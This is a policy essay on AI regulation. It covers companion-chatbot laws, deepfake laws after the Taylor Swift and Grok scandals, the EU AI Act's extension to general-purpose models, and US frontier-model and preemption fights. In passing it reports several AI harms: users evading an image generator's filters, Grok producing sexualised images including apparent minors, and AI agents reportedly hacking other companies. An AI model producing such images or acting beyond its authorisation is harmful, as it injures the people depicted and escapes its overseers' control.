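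California's law became weaker before it reached the governor. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have required operators to track how often users expressed suicidal thoughts, commission regular third-party audits and publish a summary of the findings. It would also have required them to take steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The enacted law has none of these requirements. Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

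Some of this language has reached Congress. The Conversational AI Services Act, a House bill listed in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), combines Colorado's term for the product and Colorado's ban on rewards with California's three-hour reminder. Such specific similarities suggest borrowing. The bill probably drew on a template that several legislatures used, since New York had already enacted a three-hour reminder in 2025.

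### From Taylor Swift to the TAKE IT DOWN Act

In January 2024, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X. One post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it, and the site temporarily blocked searches for her name. The news site 404 Media traced images to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's image generator, among other tools. The generator was a general-purpose product, and people had learned to evade its filters, which Microsoft then tightened.

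Within days, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue those who make, share or solicit such images. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it. The Senate passed it again on 13 January 2026, during a new scandal over images made by the chatbot Grok. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, the bill sets damages at $150,000, or $250,000 if the images are tied to assault, stalking or harassment, and the House has still not voted on it. The bill has therefore not become law despite two of the most visible deepfake scandals so far.

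The law that did pass, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, owed more to a less famous victim, Elliston Berry. She was 14 when a classmate in Texas made fake nude pictures of her and posted them on Snapchat, which took months to remove them. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas used her case as the main example for his bill, introduced in June 2024. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, after the First Lady had campaigned for it.

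The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. It also gave platforms that host users' content a year to set up a removal process. The victim sends a signed request that identifies the image, states that they did not consent to its publication and gives contact details. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty. Civil liberties groups fear that platforms will delete lawful material rather than check each request within two days.

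The act places none of these duties on the company whose software made the image. It treats a deepfake like a stolen photograph, which suits its purpose of helping victims quickly, but the software can keep producing new images while platforms remove the old ones.

### Grok and the EU's ban

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok did so, often in public replies to the women's own posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying subscribers and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the EU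 and California opened investigations.

The EU was already amending the AI Act when the scandal broke, but the Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no ban on sexual deepfake tools. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the ban to the negotiating positions that the Council and Parliament adopted in March 2026. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* linked the deal to the outrage over Grok. The recitals mention the "widespread use" of systems that make such images but do not name Grok. Because the ban entered the drafts only after the scandal, this is one of the clearest cases of a controversy spilling over into the content of broad regulation, although it added an item to an existing law.

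The final text, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), prohibits AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. Companies may not put a system on the market in two situations:

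- They intend it to produce such material.
- Its design, training or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The clause on foreseeable results matters most for general-purpose products. Most of the AI Act's duties depend on the provider's intended purpose, and xAI could say that it never intended Grok as a nudifier. Under the new ban, that is no defence if users can reliably get such images and the company has not taken adequate steps to stop them. The recitals' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently less likely, which in practice a company will have to show by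 testing its system.

Euronews (2026) reported that the May agreement made developers of large models directly responsible. This is slightly overstated, because the ban applies to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from the models inside them. The distinction hardly helps xAI, which supplies both. But a developer that only publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can argue that whoever adds an interface is the system's provider. It can also point to the exception that applies when users must first modify the software significantly.

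The ban's definition of an intimate image would also exclude much of what caused the scandal. The recitals exempt realistic partial nudity that does not reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, so a fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini is probably lawful under the Act, even if it is humiliating. The Act also does not cover individuals who make such images in private, because it does not regulate personal, non-professional use, but they are subject to national criminal law.

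### Child safety as a vehicle for federal rules

Congress was trying to protect children online before ChatGPT existed. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2022, after leaked research about Instagram's effects on teenagers. Its main provision is a *duty of care*, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from features such as endless scrolling. The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but it stalled in the House.

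In March 2026 Blackburn released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, nearly 300 pages long, which applied the same device to AI. Her office's summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists a duty of care on AI developers under "Protecting Children", but the duty is to prevent foreseeable harm to users of any age. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) reads the text more narrowly, as a duty on chatbot developers. Under either reading, the duty would cover general-purpose assistants.

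The draft took its chatbot rules for minors from the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a month after the parents' testimony. Providers would have to check ages with a government ID or another reasonable method. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, chatbots would also have to give reminders every 30 minutes, and companies could face penalties of up to $100,000. The draft also included copyright rules, audits for political bias, reports on layoffs, testing of the most powerful models and preemption of some state laws.

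Child safety was the popular core of Senator Blackburn's draft, but it did not shape every part. In *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, Calli Schroder of EPIC told Duball that the draft covered too much at once to address AI's problems meaningfully. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the risks of advanced systems, welcomed the draft's provisions on model evaluation as a starting point for negotiation.

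By June, the White House was offering to support age checks, a bill on digital replicas, and the Kids Online Safety Act in return for preemption of state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026). Many child-safety groups disliked the trade because the state laws at risk were often ones they had won.

The House and Senate then advanced different bills. On 29 June the House passed the KIDS Act package, which has no duty of care, by 267 votes to 117. Its chatbot provisions mainly require providers to tell minors they are talking to AI and not a licensed professional. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA and related bills. In *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, Birnbaum (2026) reported that the Senate package would make companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer "family accounts"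 through which parents manage a child's use of chatbots.

A wider Senate draft appeared in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it combined a duty of care for AI companies, which senators had first designed for social media feeds, with a federal power to stop the release of dangerous models. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

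According to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026), the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee had also been trying since June to add their own measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. One is the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online services. It is in a proposed amendment to the Senate version but not in the House version. The chambers had not published a joint text by 5 December, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026). Any bill that this Congress leaves unfinished must start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. So far, the TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only one of these federal proposals to have become law.

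### Reaching the model behind the product

Regulators could regulate the underlying model by testing it, requiring incident reports or making its developer liable. The two state laws provide for little testing or incident reporting. They apply to whoever offers the chatbot to the public, so OpenAI is responsible for ChatGPT but not for a companion app that another company builds on its model. That company must add its own safeguards, and a fix in one app doesn't fix the others that run on the same model.

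California's yearly reports are a poor substitute for incident reports. Operators must report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but a high number could mean either that many users were in distress or that the operator's filter was sensitive. Operators don't have to report deaths or conversations in which the safeguard failed. The audits that legislators removed would have been more informative.

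Blackburn's draft would require a Department of Energy programme to evaluate models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The programme concerns loss of control over AI and the use of AI as a weapon, not children, and it closely resembles one in Hawley and Blumenthal's separate 2025 bill. Concern about child safety would have got the programme passed without shaping its content. The threshold would also miss many of the models that worry parents, since a companion app can run on a much smaller one. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, told Duball that officials might be able to demand a company's code, training data and model weights, which she called unprecedented.

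Liability lawsuits have so far covered more of how the underlying model is developed than either state law does. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI cut short safety testing of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to release it ahead of a Google product. It asks the court to order independent audits. In such cases, the parents' lawyers can demand internal documents about training and testing. SB 243 still allows these claims because its duties add to those under other laws. It also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

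Lawsuits have limits, since they begin after someone has been hurt, and a settlement like Garcia's can keep the evidence private. Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is also hard when the person was already unwell. Blackburn's draft and the AI LEAD Act, a bill by Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin, would make it easier to sue by writing liability for defective AI into federal law. Blackburn's draft would also let federal and state attorneys general bring such cases, so enforcement would not depend on bereaved families.

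## How the EU AI Act, built on uses, was extended to general-purpose models

The American bills on chatbots mostly regulate the product that reaches the user. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also placed duties on the companies that develop the underlying models. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no such duties because its drafters assumed that every AI system was made for a particular job.

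### Intended purpose

That assumption came from EU product-safety law, which sets requirements according to what a manufacturer says a product is for. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain soil. A manufacturer must follow one European standard if it sells the fabric for roads and another if it sells it for dams.

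The proposal applied the same logic to software. It defined a system's *intended purpose* as the use specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation by its provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The intended purpose determined whether a system was high-risk. It also determined what the duties meant in practice, since a provider had to choose data and test accuracy for that purpose.

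Regulating AI by its uses suited the systems that people had been arguing about. COMPAS only scored defendants, and Amazon's abandoned tool only rated job applicants. Boine and Rolnick argue that such disputes shaped the Commission's idea of AI. Its White Paper of February 2020 gave few concrete examples of harm, and two of them were racial bias in predicting reoffending and bias in face analysis. For the latter, it cited the Gender Shades study. A citation by the drafters is better evidence of a spillover than the incident counts that Lupo compared with the Act. The EU would probably have used product-safety law even without these disputes, since it usually regulates goods sold across borders that way. The disputes better explain which uses the Commission listed and why it wrote so much about training data than why it chose product-safety law.

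General-purpose models already existed. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no single purpose, in June 2020, ten months before the proposal.

### One model, three uses

Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, pointed out that a single large language model, sold only as a tool for producing text, could write poems, grade school essays and judge CVs. The 2021 proposal would have treated these three uses very differently.

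If a poet asked the model for a sonnet, the company only had to make sure the poet knew they were talking to a machine, because poetry was not on the list of high-risk uses.

Under the proposed Act, a recruitment firm that used a general-purpose model to build a program for ranking job applicants would have been the provider of a high-risk system, because screening applications was on the list of high-risk uses. The firm would have had to manage risks throughout the system's life, use representative training data and document how the system was developed. But it would not have chosen the model's training data and probably could not have seen it. The company that chose the data would not have been the provider of a high-risk system, and the proposal did not require it to tell the firm anything.

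Suppose a teacher pasted exam answers into a company's general-purpose chatbot and asked for marks. The Commission's proposal listed assessing students as a high-risk use, but the company had not intended the chatbot for that, and the school had not developed a marking system. Under the proposal, anyone who changed a system's purpose took on the provider's duties only if the system was already high-risk, which the chatbot was not. On a strict reading, nobody was responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements.

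Classing the model as high-risk would not have been enough to solve this. Boine and Rolnick explain that the high-risk duties are designed for systems built for a purpose chosen in advance. The right test data for a system that marks exams depend on the pupils and the exam, and the developer of a general model cannot run such tests for every use that customers might find.

### The Council's three answers

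A few months after the Act was proposed, in August 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, and others warned in the public consultation that the proposal did not deal with general-purpose AI. Risto Uuk, who works for the institute and helped to shape the final provisions, describes this warning and the drafts that followed in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026).

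The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, began by exempting the developers. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, proposed a recital stating that a general-purpose system had no intended purpose. Releasing such a system "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements or obligations" in the Act. Anyone who put the system to a high-risk use would count as its provider. The recruitment firm would therefore have had all the duties and still no right to information from the developer.

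France, the next chair, reversed this in May 2022. Developers whose systems might serve high-risk uses would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management and data, but could avoid them all by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions. The list of such uses was short and specific, so a developer could have excluded them in a paragraph.

Under the Council's final text of November 2022, some of the high-risk duties would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had consulted companies, studied the effects and adopted a further act on how to apply them. The text kept the opt-out. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the Council settled the text.

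### ChatGPT, Parliament and the resistance

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The European Parliament was the only one of the three institutions that had not yet adopted a position, so it was best placed to respond. Its negotiators first tried to extend the list of high-risk uses, suggesting in February that it include AI-written text that readers could mistake for human writing.

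Helberger and Diakopoulos objected that inauthentic content was not necessarily the main danger. They proposed a separate "general-risk" category for general-purpose models that would require the largest developers to keep looking for systemic risks. They took that requirement from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms.

In its position of June 2023, Parliament proposed rules for *foundation models* themselves, defining them as models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Their developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts in testing, and register the models in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to guard against illegal output and summarise the copyrighted material they had trained on. Most of these duties would apply to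 models of any size.

Companies had been resisting the regulation of general-purpose models since at least 2022. That year OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that *TIME* published in June 2023. Also in June 2023, more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter arguing that Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness.

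Governments also challenged Parliament's approach in the autumn. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) names France, Germany, Italy and Spain among the challengers. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies developing language models. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models, under which companies would publish information about their models and face no penalties at first. Parliament's negotiators refused to accept a law without binding rules for models.

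Parliament and the member governments reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after 36 hours of talks, many of them spent on police use of face recognition. Parliament got binding duties for general-purpose models, while the governments got the heavier duties limited to the most powerful models and a code of practice that companies would help to write.

### The rules for models

The final text dropped Parliament's separate definitions of foundation models and generative AI. It uses only the term "general-purpose AI models", defined as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks and can be built into other products. Because this definition is vague, the Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 with a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video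 from text.

Developers of general-purpose models have duties on documentation, copyright and training data, and must also give companies that build on their models the information they need. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence have only the copyright and training-data duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

*Systemic risk* is a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most powerful models and can spread through the many products built on them. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need about 12 days to do that many. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold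 as posing systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament.

The computation used to train a model is easy to measure before release, but it is a rough guide to danger. In December 2023 the threshold probably covered GPT-4 but no model from a European company. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it.

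The Act states the additional duties for these models, such as evaluation and incident reporting, in a few general sentences, and the code of practice gives the detail. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft the code, which was published on 10 July 2025, about two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Companies that sign the safety chapter decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test each model against that limit, and send the Commission a report when they release the model. They must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They have two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

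More than twenty companies have signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

The final Act also changed the results for the three uses of the imaginary model.

| Use | 2021 proposal | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
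| Poetry | The developer must disclose that users are talking to AI | The developer also has the duties for all general-purpose models |
| Ranking applicants with a program built on the model | The recruitment firm has the high-risk duties, and the developer need not help | The firm has the high-risk duties, and the developer must give it information about the model |
| Marking exams in the developer's own chatbot | Arguably nobody has the provider's duties | The school has them, because it changed the chatbot's purpose |

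A limited form of the French opt-out remains in the third case. The company behind the chatbot must normally help the school comply, but it need not hand over its documentation if it has clearly said that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

### Was it a square peg?

Boine and Rolnick, writing in 2023 about Parliament's version, compare adding general-purpose models to the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole. They argue in part that the data rules for high-risk systems can reduce bias, but that better data would not stop a model from writing malware or giving dangerous advice. They also cite researchers who used a drug-discovery model to find 40,000 potential chemical weapons by reversing its preference for harmless molecules. But that model had a clear purpose, which the researchers deliberately changed, so the example illustrates the weakness of relying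 on intended purpose rather than the problem with general-purpose models.

The final Act partly meets this objection. Its systemic-risk duties do not depend on a model's intended purpose, and testing a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks makes sense whatever data it learned from. The Act does less for organisations that use the models, and the school in the example is still in the position Boine and Rolnick described. They predicted that schools and local authorities would ignore the high-risk rules, avoid general models in high-risk areas, or try to adapt the models without the money or expertise to do so.

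The legal scholar Martin Ebers objects that the new chapter breaks the Act's risk-based approach, because it regulates models regardless of what people do with them. This is a fair criticism of the basic duties, since the developer of a modest language model must publish a summary of its training data even if customers use the model only to write poetry. It is less convincing for systemic risk. If a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, regulators need to address that risk whatever purpose its provider declares.

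Uuk replies to a different criticism, that ChatGPT surprised the EU and showed that its law was obsolete. He accepts that the proposal had a gap, but argues that critics had seen it early, that ChatGPT made it politically impossible to ignore, and that legislators then adapted the text. He also points to the code of practice, which the EU can update without amending the law.

The documents support Uuk on the early warnings, but they give less support to the idea that legislators were adapting steadily. Before ChatGPT, the Council had exempted developers, then offered them an easy way to avoid the rules, and finally left most of the decision to the Commission. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably have contained some rules on general-purpose AI, since the governments had already agreed on that much, but probably not a separate set of duties for the most powerful models. So ChatGPT mainly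 affected what the rules say. It was an unusual focusing event, since no disaster had happened and millions of people liked the product.

### Would a separate law have passed?

The EU regulated general-purpose models in a law that older disputes over credit, policing and face recognition had helped to shape. A separate law on these models would have been much harder to start. Only the Commission can propose EU legislation, and the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. On a similar timetable, a law proposed in early 2023 would have entered into force in 2026, when the EU was reducing the burden of its digital rules.

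The negotiations also gave Parliament leverage it would not have had with a separate bill on models. The governments wanted an AI law before the European elections of June 2024, and they could not have one without agreeing on rules for models. France, Germany and Italy could have blocked a bill about models alone with the support of one more government, because a law fails in the Council if at least four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population oppose it.

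The fate of the AI Liability Directive supports this view. The Commission proposed it as a separate law in September 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

However, the three governments opposed only binding rules in 2023, so a separate law limited to documentation might have passed. California and New York have since passed separate laws on the most advanced models, although neither needed 27 countries to agree. On balance, a separate EU law was possible, but it would probably have come later and required less.

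Using the AI Act to regulate general-purpose models also had a drawback. It is a product-safety law, so it mainly applies once a company puts a model on the market, but some dangers can arise earlier, when the company is testing the model or using it internally.

### The delayed half

The EU has postponed the AI Act's older duties on high-risk uses but kept its newer duties on general-purpose models on schedule. It has not delayed the list of banned practices, which also concerns uses.

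The high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation, part of the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and moved these duties to December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028 and delayed the fundamental rights impact assessment for public bodies. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

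The regulation cites both late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies as causes of the delay. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the first, on quality management, did not appear until October 2026. The code of practice for general-purpose models took less than a year to write, partly because it concerned a few dozen companies rather than thousands.

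Politics may also have played a part. Most leading model developers are American, whereas the high-risk rules affect many European companies that sell or use AI.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by investigating developers, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

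In July the Commission adopted procedural rules that let it evaluate a model through its API, the interface that other software uses to reach it (Sorainen, *European Legal Update*, 2026). By the end of the month it had also set up a 38-person enforcement team (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). The amending regulation made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, so the office generally supervises both ChatGPT and the model behind it.

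The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at large AI companies.

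In October Euronews reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. In late November Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning the two companies.

The delay to the high-risk duties leaves a gap between the Act's rules on uses and its rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission still gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, but until December 2027 the Act will not require a recruitment firm to check whether its program ranks women below equally qualified men. The developer of the underlying model must look for systemic risks, but bias in one customer's hiring is unlikely to count as one. Until the high-risk duties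 apply, applicants can rely only on data protection and discrimination law. If the firm has its program on the market before the deadline and does not redesign it, those duties may never apply to it.

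## Frontier-model laws in California and New York and the fight over federal preemption

The EU extended a law about uses of AI to cover general-purpose models, whereas California Senator Scott Wiener started with the models themselves. His bill, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, dealt with *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and with harms that had not happened yet, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It was not a response to a particular harm such as a wrongful arrest or a refused loan. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that had published a one-sentence statement in 2023 ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The state laws that followed also grew out of a general worry about powerful AI, so they serve as a comparison for the other cases.

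### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely before they trained it. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. An outside auditor would have checked each developer every year from 2026.

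OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI told Wiener in August 2024 that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government instead of a patchwork of state laws. The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom's main objection used the same reasoning as the EU's rules on uses. He said the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

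Martin Ebers makes much the same complaint about the EU's rules for models. That complaint carries little weight against SB 1047, because the dangers the bill addressed, such as help with making a nerve agent, do not depend on what a developer sells the model for. The warning about small models is harder to dismiss, but it supports covering more models, while the complaint about basic functions supports covering fewer.

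Newsom's objection about deployment was probably not decisive. A year later he signed a law that has the same computing threshold and also applies regardless of where a model is deployed. The new law was much lighter, which suggests that he cared more about the burden on developers than about whether a law regulates models or uses.

### The expert report and the laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier models. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents. It also recommended outside evaluations and whistleblower protections.

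The experts drew on controversies in other industries. Tobacco companies, for example, had kept their own evidence about smoking from the public, and the experts took this as a reason to require disclosure early. Frontier rules therefore also grew partly out of older disputes, though not disputes over a use of AI. The report accepted training computation as a first filter but advised against relying on it alone, and suggested legislators might also consider a model's reach, such as its number of users.

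Wiener turned several of the recommendations into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law closely resembles SB 53.

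| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Developers of covered models | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $500 million |
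| Publication | Safety protocol | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | A share of the cost of training computation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

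Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in a *frontier AI framework* how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company must follow its framework, but it also chooses the limits, so it can comply by choosing lax ones and keeping to them. Large developers must also regularly send California's emergency services office private summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

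Illinois legislators went further in 2026. Their SB 315 would require large developers to hire independent auditors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares the state laws with a federal draft. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature when the comparison appeared in June.

### The moratorium of 2025

*Preemption* occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress often preempts state rules by replacing them with a federal rule. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, without any federal replacement. Laws that applied to AI and other technology alike could have remained enforceable.

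SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still bills. The most ambitious state law the moratorium would have affected was Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination. Governor Polis, who had signed that act with reservations, supported the moratorium.

StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* (2025) describes Senator Ted Cruz's attempts to get the moratorium through the Senate. His first version required states to comply with it to receive their share of a $42 billion broadband programme. After the Senate's parliamentarian asked for a rewrite, he offered access to a new $500 million fund instead. He then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn that exempted laws protecting children online and people's names, images and likenesses.

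Blackburn withdrew her support on 30 June, saying that the language could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The next day the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. More than 260 state legislators had also opposed it, citing harms from deepfake scams to algorithmic discrimination. The arguments that defeated the moratorium had little to do with frontier models, but they helped Wiener's new bill, which was then before the California Assembly.

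### The executive order and the White House framework

Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption through the annual defence bill and gave up in early December 2025. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so this order works indirectly. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money, and directed officials to draft a preemption law for Congress that would leave child-safety rules alone. The White House also directly pressured Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah, as MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) recounts.

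The order's three main reasons are that fifty sets of rules are costly to follow, especially for start-ups, that some state laws force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. It uses Colorado's act as an example of the second, on the theory that a company might have to falsify a model's results to avoid unequal outcomes. A draft that leaked in November also cited California's transparency measures, according to the law firm Reed Smith, but the signed order names only Colorado's act.

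On 20 March 2026 the White House published its recommendations for Congress. They cover seven areas, from child protection to copyright, and call for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of state laws that impose undue burdens. The law firm Proskauer (2026) notes that the administration wanted a law by the end of the year.

The framework's recommendations on preemption treat frontier and discrimination laws separately. It recommends that states not regulate AI development. According to the legal publication Lawfare, this would threaten SB 53's requirement of a safety framework more than its requirement of incident reports. It also recommends that states not penalise developers for third parties' unlawful use of their models, which would have affected the duty of care that Colorado's 2024 act placed on developers. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers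 Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that state legislators noticed both kinds of law were at risk. Democrats in Congress announced a bill to repeal the December order.

### The House drafts

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that "specifically" regulates the development of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use, sell or deploy AI.

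The draft would also have replaced the state duties with federal ones. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as in California, and licensed private organisations would check every six months whether the developers were managing catastrophic risks adequately. State attorneys general could help enforce the rules. The lead agency would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the center, up from an appropriation of $15 million.

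The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sorts state laws into three groups. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would be "federalized". Two California laws that Newsom signed in the same month he vetoed SB 1047 would no longer apply, one wholly and one in part. One of the two requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other requires large companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. Laws on civil rights, privacy, labour and child sexual abuse material would remain, as would product liability claims.

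"Federalized" is too favorable a word for what would happen to SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, leader of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the newspaper that the draft turned a floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. States would be unable to add duties if a new danger appeared.

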